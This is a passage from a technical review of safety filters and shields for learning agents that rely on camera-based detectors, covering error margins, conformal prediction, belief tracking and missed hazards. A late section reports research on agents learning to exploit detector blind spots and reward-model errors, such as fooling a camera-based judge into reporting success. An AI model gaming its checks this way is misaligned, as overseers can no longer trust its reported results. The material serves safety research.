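In the last row, the true gap may be as short as 4 metres, and the vehicle needs 4.5 metres to stop. Full braking is still safe if earlier, more accurate measurements established that the vehicle could stop in time. If this is the first measurement, the proof doesn't apply, because it requires the invariant to hold at the start and this measurement can't confirm that it does.

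These values of ε are realistic for a camera in a street. The camera-only system in Deniz and Koçyiğit's tests had an average position error of 0.69 metres, and a bound has to be larger than the average. The position margin doesn't grow with speed, so it matters less on a motorway, where stopping distances are long, than in a tight space. If the margin is 0.5 metres, a ground robot can't pass through a doorway that leaves it 0.25 metres of clearance, however slowly it moves. An agent that learns behind this filter will at best converge to a policy that avoids such doorways.

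### Barrier functions with a margin for measurement error

The robot-arm filters described earlier mostly lack such margins. Agarwal and Raghunathan state that each step of their method satisfies the barrier condition only for the latest estimate of the hazard's position, and they list bounds on perception errors among the additions that could strengthen the guarantee.

A method for adding them has existed since 2020. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the barrier condition by the most that an error of size ε could change it. Write p = ∇h · f for the part of the rate of change of h that doesn't depend on the action, and q = ∇h · g for the effect of the action u. Their condition, evaluated at the estimated state, is

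$$p + q\,u \ \ge\ -\alpha h + \varepsilon\,(L_p + L_{\alpha h} + L_q \|u\|)$$

Each L is a Lipschitz constant, the most a quantity can change per unit of change in the state. If ε is zero, the ordinary barrier condition remains.

When the gripper moves straight at the flat side of a box, only h depends on the position, so the condition reduces to u ≤ α(h − ε). As in the braking example, the error bound is subtracted from the measured gap. With α = 10, a measured gap of 2 centimetres and an error of up to 0.5 centimetres, the speed limit falls from 0.2 to 0.15 metres per second.

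Near a round obstacle, the last term matters too, because a position error also changes the direction that leads away from the obstacle. Ten centimetres from the centre, a 1-centimetre error can turn that direction by about 6 degrees. A wrong direction can affect the gap more when the gripper moves faster, so the condition penalises large actions. With this penalty, the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic one, but the problem is still convex, so a standard solver can reliably find the best solution.

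If ε is too large, no action may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues prove that one always exists if, at every safe state,

$$\varepsilon < \max\left\{\frac{\|q\|}{2L_q},\ \frac{p + \alpha h}{2(L_p + L_{\alpha h})}\right\}$$

Either the actions must have enough effect to correct the error, or the system must be safe enough without them. For a gripper with no speed limit and a round obstacle with a radius of 10 centimetres, the first term gives a limit of 5 centimetres. Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to set the accuracy that the vision system needs. It shows where errors must be smallest, and Dean and colleagues use it to work out how densely to collect training images around each state.

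The filter was tested on a simulated Segway that must not lean too far. A vision model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the vehicle's position and angle from a fixed camera. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter and stayed inside it under the new one, which assumed an error bound of ε = 0.2. The largest error in the second run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem didn't cover that run. The Lipschitz constants were also estimates, taken from a grid of sample states. The margin helped in this one simulated case, but the test doesn't confirm the guarantee.

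*ATOM-CBF* (2025), a method for unfamiliar inputs, starts from this approach and describes it as providing safety under static, bounded perception errors.

### Filters for unknown or larger errors

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) gives a way to build the filter without knowing ε. It replaces the tightening term with a function of ‖q‖, such as γ₁‖q‖ + γ₂‖q‖², where the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. If the actions have no limits, this works whenever an ordinary barrier function exists, unlike the method by Dean and colleagues. The guarantee covers the original safe set when errors are small, and an enlarged set when they are larger but within a second threshold.

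For the gripper, ‖q‖ is 1, so the speed limit becomes u ≤ αh − (γ₁ + γ₂). If γ₁ + γ₂ is 0.05 metres per second and α is 10, errors of up to 0.5 centimetres are harmless. If the error reaches 1.5 centimetres, the gripper is only guaranteed to go no more than 1 centimetre past the surface of the box. That may be acceptable if the box has a padded edge or if the safe set was drawn 1 centimetre smaller than necessary. Engineers still need an error bound to know which guarantee they have.

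Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ can also make the system too cautious. When Nanayakkara and colleagues set both to 2 and applied a small error in a simulated corridor, the robot stayed near the middle instead of following its planned path. Very large values can even reduce the tolerance for errors, because the controller reacts strongly to tiny changes in the estimate. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts robust barrier functions while the robot is moving, so the designer doesn't have to choose one level of caution in advance.

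A filter can instead look for one action that is safe for every possible state, as the braking check does. This works for braking but can fail for steering. If an obstacle is directly ahead and the robot's sideways position is uncertain, turning left may be safe from some possible positions and turning right may be safe from others. No single turn is safe from all of them, so the robot stops or slows down, although either turn might have worked from its true position. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, find that such filters are overly cautious, while filters that add a margin at the estimated state tend to allow collisions as errors grow.

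Their compromise uses the worst case over all possible states for p + αh, which doesn't depend on the action, and the estimated state for q. The robot can then commit to one side. The resulting action may still be unsafe if the estimate of q is too far off, so a second calculation checks whether the remaining safety margin covers the largest possible error in the action's effect. If it does, the action satisfies the barrier condition at the true state; otherwise, that step has no guarantee.

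Rober and colleagues also train a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee. With this version, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot crossed a field of obstacles despite position errors that made it collide when it used an ordinary barrier filter.

Most of these methods assume that the machine can always act strongly enough to satisfy the condition. Brakes and motors have limits, so even a valid error bound may leave the filter with no allowed action. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a fallback controller, much as the invariant for the braking vehicle relies on full braking. At each moment, the filter predicts the path the system would follow under the fallback from the estimated state, and surrounds it with an envelope wide enough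 to contain the true path. The filter keeps the system in states from which the whole envelope stays safe until it reaches a small region, such as a standstill, where the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely.

van Wijk and colleagues prove that an allowed action always exists under this scheme, even with limited actions and an imperfect estimate. The proof requires bounded sensor noise and an estimator with a known error bound. It also assumes an exact motion model, so a wet road that weakens the brakes would invalidate it even if every measurement were accurate.

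## What is guaranteed when errors are known only as probabilities

The guarantees in the previous section need a hard limit on the detector's error, but testing can only show how often errors of a given size occur. This supports a weaker statement, for example that the true position lies within 12 centimetres of the detected one with a probability of 99%. A filter can use this radius just as it would use ε. The remaining 1% is a problem because the chance of at least one larger error grows over many decisions, and because the filter influences which images the detector receives.

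### A radius from 999 measured errors

Conformal prediction derives the radius from a list of measured errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. Engineers run the finished detector on n calibration images that played no part in its training, record the position error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If α is the acceptable probability of a larger error, the radius is the error at rank

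$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and α = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the radius is the 990th smallest error.

If the next image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a joint ranking with the calibration errors. In 990 of those places, it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error, so the radius covers it with a probability of at least 99%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the detector is poor, though a poor detector gets a larger radius.

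High probabilities need a lot of data. In a list of 999 errors, the radius for 99.9% is the error at rank 999, the largest in the list. The radius for 99.99% would be the error at rank 1,000, which doesn't exist. Engineers would need at least 9,999 images to get a finite radius at that probability.

The filter then allows an action only if it is safe for every position within the radius. Suppose engineers calibrate the error in the gap directly. The 990th smallest error is 0.2 metres, which gives the 99% radius, and the largest is 0.5 metres, which gives the 99.9% radius. In the earlier example, a vehicle at 6 metres per second needed a gap of 7.5 metres to coast. If the detected gap is 7.8 metres, a filter with the 99% radius tests coasting at 7.6 metres and allows it. With the 99.9% radius, the filter tests coasting at 7.3 metres and blocks it.

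The probabilities of error can add up across objects. If the detector locates the robot and five hazards, each with its own 99% radius, the probability that all six radii hold at once is only guaranteed to be at least 94%. Engineers can avoid this by setting a single radius for all detected objects from the largest error in each calibration image. That radius still doesn't account for objects the detector misses.

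The 99% is also an average over easy and hard images. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right about one group of people, who make up 90% of cases, and always wrong about the other 10%. Its coverage is still 90%. If glare affects only 1% of images, a 99% radius could fail in all of them and hold in every other image. No method can guarantee 99% for each image without further assumptions.

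Engineers can still reduce the imbalance by calibrating separately for images with glare, which takes at least 99 such images for a 99% radius. They can also divide each error by an indicator of difficulty, such as the object's distance, before sorting. If the 990th smallest ratio is 0.02, the radius is 10 centimetres for an object 5 metres away and 60 centimetres for one 30 metres away.

### Per image, per run and per calibration dataset

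"99% safe" can mean at least three things, and the procedure above provides only the weakest, which is a 99% probability that the detection error stays within the radius for one new image. When it does, an action that passes the check is safe at the true position, but the action may still be safe when the error exceeds the radius, for instance because the hazard is far away.

If errors in different images are independent, the radius holds throughout a run of 20 decisions with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For one minute at ten decisions per second, the probability is 0.2%. Errors in consecutive images are related, so the true probability could be higher. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is 80% for 20 decisions and zero for 100.

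To get a 99% guarantee for a whole run, engineers can calibrate on runs instead of images. They record 999 runs, note the largest error in each, and use the 990th smallest as the radius. This radius covers the error in every image of the next run with a probability of 99%, provided the next run resembles the recorded ones. It is larger than a radius calibrated on images, and computing it requires the true positions throughout all 999 runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to control barrier functions, also computes one score per trajectory.

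In the third meaning, the 99% is an average over all the calibration datasets that engineers might have collected, but they have only one. If the errors in it happen to be unusually small, the radius will be too small for as long as the filter uses it. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the coverage, where coverage is the share of new cases whose errors fall within the radius.

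The spread around that mean has an exact formula. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives it for a radius equal to the m-th smallest of N errors:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(m,\ N - m + 1)$$

If the radius is set to the 990th smallest of 999 calibration errors, its true coverage follows a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The true coverage is below 99% for about 46% of calibration datasets and below 98.5% for about 7%.

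Engineers who want more certainty can choose a higher rank. If they use the 995th smallest error as the radius, about 97% of calibration datasets will give a radius that covers at least 99% of new images. This guarantee still applies to each image separately, so a run of 20 decisions needs the same correction as before.

### A conformal shield for a taxiing aeroplane

The conformal shield by Scarbro and colleagues, which keeps an aeroplane on a taxiway, has two parts that engineers can build separately. The first is an ordinary shield, which assumes that the aeroplane's position is always known. Its model has 15 positions, each combining one of five distances from the centre line with one of three headings. One time in ten, the aeroplane takes a different action from the one the controller chose, for example because of wind.

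For each position and action, a program computes the risk of leaving the safe range within five steps, assuming every later action is as safe as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most λ.

The second part is the vision system. In the experiments, a small simulated robot with a camera replaced the aeroplane. The researchers collected 5,500 images and reserved 15% for calibration. Since the network classifies images instead of estimating coordinates, the calibration score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true class. If the resulting limit is 0.95, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.05. For example, if the network gives the five distances probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.06, 0.015 and 0.005, the set contains the first three.

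The possible headings form a separate set, and the shield considers every combination of distance and heading. With three possible distances and two possible headings, an action must be acceptable for all six combinations.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for the first part alone, with perfect perception. The probability of leaving the safe range within n steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

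| Steps | Bound for λ = 0.1 | Bound for λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.958 | 0.030 |

With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, the theorem only limits the probability of failure in a 30-step run to 95.8%, which is almost no guarantee. The bound grows with the number of steps because the shield computes each action's risk as if the agent will act cautiously afterwards, but the agent may take another risk of λ at the next step. Scarbro and colleagues give an example in which an agent does this and its probability of failure equals the bound. Looking further ahead when computing the risk doesn't improve the bound in that example.

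The theorem also assumes that the aeroplane never reaches a stuck state. In another example by Scarbro and colleagues, an allowed action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so there can be no general bound on the probability of getting stuck, even with perfect perception.

The researchers built a model from the real vision system's observed error rates and used it to compute the probabilities that the aeroplane would fail, get stuck or finish. They compared coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage produced larger sets of positions, so the aeroplane failed less often but got stuck more often. A lower λ also made it get stuck more often.

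The baseline was an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single best guess. Every position had at least one allowed action, so this shield never left the agent without one. At 95% coverage, the conformal shield finished more runs than the ordinary shield, but it finished fewer at the two higher coverage levels.

### The filter changes which images the detector receives

Scarbro and colleagues hoped to prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, each action the conformal shield allows has a risk of at most λ at the true position, but they acknowledge that they have not done so. The proof would be simple if the calibration images came from the same distribution of positions that the shielded aeroplane visits. However, the initial calibration data come from a system without the shield, and adding the shield changes where the aeroplane goes.

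The effect can be large even if the detector stays the same. Suppose the detector's error is always within its 99% radius near the centre line, but only 90% of the time near the edge. If 10% of the calibration images were taken near the edge, average coverage is 99%. If the shielded aeroplane spends 40% of its time there, average coverage falls to 96%.

Collecting new calibration images with the shield in place would help, but the new radius changes the shield, which again changes the positions the agent visits. Scarbro and colleagues propose repeating the process and leave its analysis to future work. For an agent that learns behind the filter, as in VSRL, the problem recurs throughout training because every policy update changes the positions the agent visits.

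A possible solution is to enlarge the radius before each change of policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does this for robots among others that react to them, where a new plan changes how the others move. If q is the radius calibrated under the current policy, the next policy must be safe with the radius

$$r = q + M$$

where M limits how much the change of policy can increase the errors. If q is 12 centimetres and M is 5, the new policy has to be safe with a radius of 17 centimetres. After it has run, its own data provide the next q. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* uses a similar offset.

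This restores the guarantee if M is correct. For a camera, engineers would have to know how much worse the detector can be in places the vehicle has not yet visited, which is close to knowing a hard error bound.

### Carrying a set of beliefs through time

Scarbro and Mangal avoid this dependence on the policy by measuring errors separately for each true state. For every state s and output o, they estimate Z(o | s), the probability that the detector outputs o when the true state is s. A new policy changes how often the vehicle is near the edge, but not how often the detector is wrong about an image taken there. A change in conditions, such as new lighting, can still alter these probabilities.

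The estimates come from limited data, so the method uses an interval for each one. If the detector misread 10 of 200 images of a state in a particular way, the estimated rate is 5%, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%. If it never made that mistake in 200 images, the rate could still be as high as 1.8%. With 16 states and 16 outputs, there are 256 intervals, and they all have to be right at the same time. Ensuring this with 95% confidence raises the upper limit for a mistake that never occurred from 1.8% to 4.5%.

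At run time, the filter tracks a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state. After each action, it uses the motion model to predict the new probabilities. It then multiplies each state's probability by the probability that the state would produce the detector's latest output, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because the error rates are intervals, the filter gets a set of beliefs instead of one.

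Scarbro and Mangal illustrate this with two states and an action that doesn't change the state. The probability of state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports an output that state 1 produces with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9, and state 2 with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if every uncertain number takes the value least favourable to it, and highest in the opposite case:

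$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54 \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.87$$

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. The filter allows an action if its probability of being safe is at least β under every belief in the set. With β = 0.6, it blocks this action because the lowest such probability is 0.54. A filter that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate a single probability of 0.73 and allow the action.

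If the detector reports the same output again, the lowest value rises to 0.67 and the action passes. A conformal shield that looks at each image separately can't combine evidence across images. But the calculation counts the second image as new evidence. If the same glare caused the same misreading twice, the second image adds no information, and 0.67 is too high.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. The filter therefore uses linear programming to find a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability, and stores only these limits. They always enclose the exact set, so the simplification can make the filter block extra actions but never allow one that would be blocked using the exact set.

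### How the guarantee decays

Let γ be the smallest probability that an action which is acceptable at the true state keeps the system in the safe set for one more step. Scarbro and Mangal prove that the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

The theorem requires all the error rates to lie within their intervals, which is true with a chosen confidence over the calibration data. It therefore combines a probability per run with a confidence per calibration dataset. With γ = 1, as in all four of their test problems, the bound depends only on β and the number of decisions:

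| β | 20 decisions | 100 decisions | 600 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

At ten decisions per second, guaranteeing 99% safety for one minute, or 600 decisions, would require a β of about 0.99998. Uncertain motion makes the bound fall faster. If β and γ are both 0.99, the bound after 20 decisions is 0.67, compared with 0.82 if motion were certain.

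When errors are known only as probabilities, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure can fall slightly with each decision. It does not fall in the proofs with a hard error bound, because every allowed action preserves the invariant with certainty. The probabilistic guarantee is also pessimistic, because it counts every action that is unacceptable at the true state as a failure, although such actions often do not lead to one. In the taxiing test with β = 0.95, 66% of runs avoided failure, compared with a guaranteed 36%. In a grid world with obstacles and runs of 25 decisions, the figures were 94% and 28%.

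### Keeping only the set of possible states

A filter can avoid the decay by ignoring probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that keeps a list of every state the system could be in, given all the actions and observations so far. The list resembles the rolling range of positions in the previous section. Building it requires knowing which movements and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

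Before the system runs, a solver finds the lists from which the agent can stay safe forever and be certain to reach its goal. The shield allows an action only if every list that could follow is among them. Including the goal matters because a rule that only avoids danger may leave the agent with no allowed action.

If the model includes everything that can happen, the guarantee is absolute and holds for any number of steps. In six grid-world problems, agents trained with this shield never violated the specification, while agents trained without it committed violations in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes. In one problem, the agent had to evade a faster robot that it could see only at close range. When the list of possible robot positions grew so long that the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, the agent scanned the whole grid, which shortened the list.

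A learned detector can make the lists of possible states too long to be useful. Almost any confusion between two nearby positions will occur at least once in a large test, and it then counts as possible. As Scarbro and Mangal point out, the method treats a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001. One very unlikely position near the opposite edge of the taxiway can therefore block every action.

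On the taxiing problem, the solver found no list from which safety was certain, so the shield blocked almost every run from the first step. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the system to start from such a list.

### How often the filters failed or got stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared five filters on four problems. TaxiNet is the taxiing problem, with error rates from a real vision system. Obstacle is a grid with 50 states, but the detector has only three possible outputs. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole, and the detector nearly always identifies the state. In Refuel, a vehicle must avoid obstacles and not run out of fuel, and the observations hide both dangers.

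The same learned controller proposed the actions for every filter, and each filter had 200 runs of 15 to 30 steps per setting. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. For each filter with a threshold β, it shows the results for the β with the fewest failures.

| Filter | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
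| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Set of beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| List of possible states | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many lists |

A low failure rate means little if nearly every run gets stuck. On TaxiNet, the filter that used only the latest output and the one by Carr and colleagues completed no runs. On the two problems where the filter that tracks a set of beliefs was fast enough to run, it had fewer failures than the filter that tracks a single belief, but it got stuck more often. The filter with sampled beliefs tracks 500 example beliefs instead of enclosing the whole set, so it is faster but has no guarantee.

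Simpler filters did better when Scarbro and Mangal chose β to complete as many runs as possible. The filter with a single belief then completed 63% of runs on TaxiNet and 42% on Obstacle, compared with 53% and 31% for the filter with a set of beliefs. On Refuel, the filter with no memory completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%, while the single-belief filter completed 62% and failed in 0.5%. On CartPole, all the filters that could run did about equally well, because one output is usually enough to identify the state.

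A stricter threshold didn't always reduce failures, either. On TaxiNet, the failure rate of the filter that uses a set of beliefs rose from 25.5% to 34% when β was raised from 0.90 to 0.95. With 200 runs per setting, chance could explain much of that difference. Because of this chance variation, picking the best of nine thresholds after the runs makes each filter look somewhat better than it is.

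Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield on TaxiNet, using the simulated images from the earlier study for all methods:

| Filter and setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Set of beliefs, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield had the fewest failures, but it got stuck in most runs. At 95%, it failed in three quarters of runs and completed slightly more than the set of beliefs, a difference well within the margin of error. The failure rate is less surprising when coverage is considered over a whole run, since independent sets with 95% coverage would all be correct in only 36% of 20-step runs. The single belief completed the most runs but failed in almost half. None of these results would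 be acceptable for a real aeroplane. The test also assumed that the calibration images still matched the positions visited, so it didn't measure how the filter affected its own coverage.

Computing time limits the stronger methods. On TaxiNet, one check took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the set of beliefs. At ten decisions per second, an 83-millisecond check leaves 17 milliseconds for the detector and everything else.

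Like other shields, these belief filters need a finite list of states, so engineers would have to divide the floor into cells and account for the rounding, for instance by lowering γ. On a 100-by-100 grid, a single hazard could be in any of 10,000 cells. A full table of the probability of each reported cell given each true cell would have 100 million entries, each needing its own interval.

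## Missed objects and unfamiliar scenes

The filter subtracts a safety margin from the measured distance between the agent and a hazard. If the detector misses the hazard, there is no measured distance, so even a very large margin does not help.

### How a miss enlarges the safe action set

In the earlier example with two hazards, a vehicle was moving at 6 metres per second with a wall 8 metres ahead and a pedestrian 10 metres ahead who might walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Only full braking was safe. Suppose a bollard now stands in place of the wall. The filter's result depends on which objects the detector lists:

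| Detector's list | Allowed accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Bollard and pedestrian (correct) | −4 |
| Bollard only | 0, −4 |
| Pedestrian only | −4 |
| Nothing | +2, 0, −4 |
| Bollard, pedestrian and a phantom 4 m ahead | none |

If the detector misses only the bollard, the vehicle must still brake at this decision because of the pedestrian. But missing the pedestrian at even one decision could lead to a collision, because the vehicle is then allowed to coast. At the next decision, half a second later, the gap to the pedestrian could be 6.25 metres, but the vehicle needs 6.75 metres to stop safely. Even if the detector now finds the pedestrian and the vehicle brakes fully, they could collide while the vehicle is still moving at 1 metre per second.

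The filter allows an action if the controller monitor permits it for every detected hazard. If the detector misses every hazard, the filter allows every action without warning.

VSRL's first assumption rules out missed objects, but the version of the safety theorem in Hunt and colleagues' appendix omits that assumption. That version can therefore hold even when the robot drives into a hazard. If the detector never reports the hazard, the coordinates it does report can satisfy the safety specification and follow the models until impact.

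A phantom object can block actions that are actually safe. Even full braking needs 4.5 metres for a fixed object, so a phantom 4 metres ahead blocks all three actions. If the fallback needs no check, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, which is safe unless another vehicle is close behind. The robot-arm filter KNOWS, by Park and colleagues, makes an emergency stop when no movement meets its conditions. A phantom can trigger that stop, but a missed object removes a condition and makes the stop less likely.

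### How often detectors miss hazards that matter

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control with public investigation reports in *Perception Simplex*. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her as a result. Bansal and colleagues note that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

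General miss rates, such as the 36% of people that YOLOv8 missed in the photographs described earlier, include many objects that no vehicle would need to avoid. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted errors that affect braking, using front-camera recordings from three driving datasets and a small version of YOLOv8. Much like a safety filter, a controller calculated the deceleration needed to stop in time for each object in the vehicle's path, and the object requiring the most deceleration determined whether the vehicle braked.

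A braking episode is an unbroken run of images in which the labelled objects require braking. The controller misses an episode if it never brakes during it. The results for images reduced to 960 pixels on the long side and for full-size images were:

| Dataset | Episodes missed, 960 pixels | Episodes missed, full size | Unnecessary braking, 960 pixels | Unnecessary braking, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
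| nuScenes | 30.6% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 33.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | 17.9% | 17.4% | 29.4% | 31.1% |
| Argoverse-HD | 47.9% | 45.1% | 66.4% | 63.6% |

The last two columns give the share of all braking runs in which nothing required braking. Some of these errors come from poor estimates of distance or speed, so the table does not isolate missed objects, but it shows that sharper images alone did not solve the problem.

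Pham Cong and colleagues also propose a way to decide which parts of the image to check again more closely. Their method inserts an imaginary object at many positions and checks whether the controller's action would change. In the example above, an imaginary bollard would rule out coasting only if it were less than 7.5 metres away. The method reruns the detector at higher resolution on the parts of the image where an unseen object would change the action, and on the objects that justify the current action. It repeats this until no new part of the image needs checking.

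On the three datasets, the method recovered 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking but that the low-resolution detector had missed. The detector also missed most of the others at higher resolution. For pedestrians and cyclists, the method recovered only 24–45%. A theorem gives conditions under which the method produces the same action as running the high-resolution detector on the whole image. But that detector makes mistakes too, so the method lowers the failure rate without proving safety.

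The researchers then let the controller brake in a simulator, on 155 routes with three runs each. Preventable collisions occurred in 1.5% of runs with the low-resolution detector, 1.1% with whole images at 960 pixels, and 0.4% with the new method. There were only a few collisions in each case, and the difference between the last two rates is not statistically significant.

In tests of learned driving systems, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes 10.6–20.7% of collisions to undetected objects and 71–85% to detected objects. A filter with a correct monitor could prevent many of the collisions involving detected objects, but those involving undetected objects would remain.

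### Why exploration makes misses more likely

As an agent learns by trial and error, its actions determine which images the detector receives. VSRL's detector learned from pasted pictures, which were enough for simple games, but a real robot exploring a warehouse would soon see hazards half hidden behind a shelf or so close that they fill the image. The filter blocks actions based on detected coordinates, so it does not keep the agent away from places where the detector works badly.

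Scarbro and Mangal measure error rates separately for each state, so their method can handle a change of policy. It protects against changed conditions, such as new lighting, only while the true error rates stay inside the estimated intervals. A robot that is exploring can face a changed policy and changed conditions at the same time.

When the detector misses a hazard, the agent's own policy is the only protection, and training with a filter can make that policy worse at avoiding hazards. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that an agent's dependence on its filter is not a problem if the filter stays in place after training. But a filter that relies on camera detections does not protect against a hazard the detector misses, even if the filter stays in place.

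*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested such dependence in a game where two snakes compete for apples. Each policy played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield did better than all those trained with one, including an agent that lost 100 points for every blocked action. Fulton and colleagues also penalised blocked actions in their Road Runner system, but this lowered performance and did not steer the agent away from unsafe states. A penalty worked better in the drone experiments described earlier. Because the results are mixed, engineers can't rely on a penalty to produce a policy that is safe when the detector fails.

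### Learning to profit from detector errors

An agent exploring at random finds a detector's blind spots by accident, but learning can make it return to them. In the game of messes described earlier, the best policy that the filter allows crashes into an obstacle that the detector always misses. Testing the detector would give little warning of this. If obstacles can stand in 100 positions and the detector fails at one of them, a test with randomly placed obstacles gives a miss rate of 1%. But an agent that learns to crash at that position whenever an obstacle stands there will crash much more often than a 1% miss rate would suggest.

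A penalty for blocked proposals would strengthen the agent's incentive to crash where the detector misses hazards, since the agent would lose points only for approaching hazards that the detector finds. The result that a filter does not reduce reward does not apply here, because it assumes a filter that prevents every violation. *FAITH* points out that its learned filter only approximates such a filter, so the result doesn't guarantee anything about its finished controller.

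For safety filters, this danger seems to be only theoretical so far. The VSRL experiments recorded no unsafe actions, and even the unfiltered agent in the game of messes did not learn to benefit from crashes. However, researchers have observed the same mechanism when a vision model supplies the reward.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A vision model, Robometer, scored each attempt from eight images. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawers instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts rose by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

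The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each type of training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before either type of training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. In a second simulated task, Luo and colleagues had predicted a problem in one of three layouts. In that layout, the share of attempts in which the arm stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

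A standard accuracy test did not reveal the weakness because most failures were easy to recognise and dominated the average. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Robometer scored 0.85 at telling successes from failures, but only 0.54 at telling successes from wrong-drawer attempts. A detector's average miss rate can similarly hide a high miss rate on particular kinds of objects or scenes.

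Luo and colleagues predict the effect before training by checking whether a type of failure scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. Engineers could check a filter in a similar way by comparing the rewards of early runs in which the detector missed a hazard with those of other runs.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts another example, an early case in which people judged from a single camera view whether a robot was holding an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes policies that learned to arrange the camera or objects so that a vision model wrongly reported success. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which an agent trained on an inaccurate model of its environment finds behaviour that works only in the model.

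In the cases with a learned reward, training directly favours whatever raises the vision model's score. An agent behind a safety filter gains from a detector error only when a dangerous action would earn it more reward, so its incentive to exploit errors is probably weaker, but nobody has measured it. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows that people can also make detectors fail on purpose. Hunt and colleagues named protection against such interference as the next step for VSRL.

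### Remembering and counting hazards

The safety proof assumes that the detector finds every hazard. A defence can restore the proof only if it replaces that assumption with one that engineers can check, and other defences can only make failures rarer.

The simplest defence is to keep a hazard on the list after the detector loses it. Suppose the detector found the pedestrian at 13.75 metres, half a second before the miss in the example. Since then, the vehicle has travelled 3 metres and the pedestrian at most 0.75, so the gap is at least 10 metres. A filter using this figure still blocks coasting. The proof for the braking vehicle applies again, provided the detector found the pedestrian in time and the pedestrian's assumed top speed is correct.

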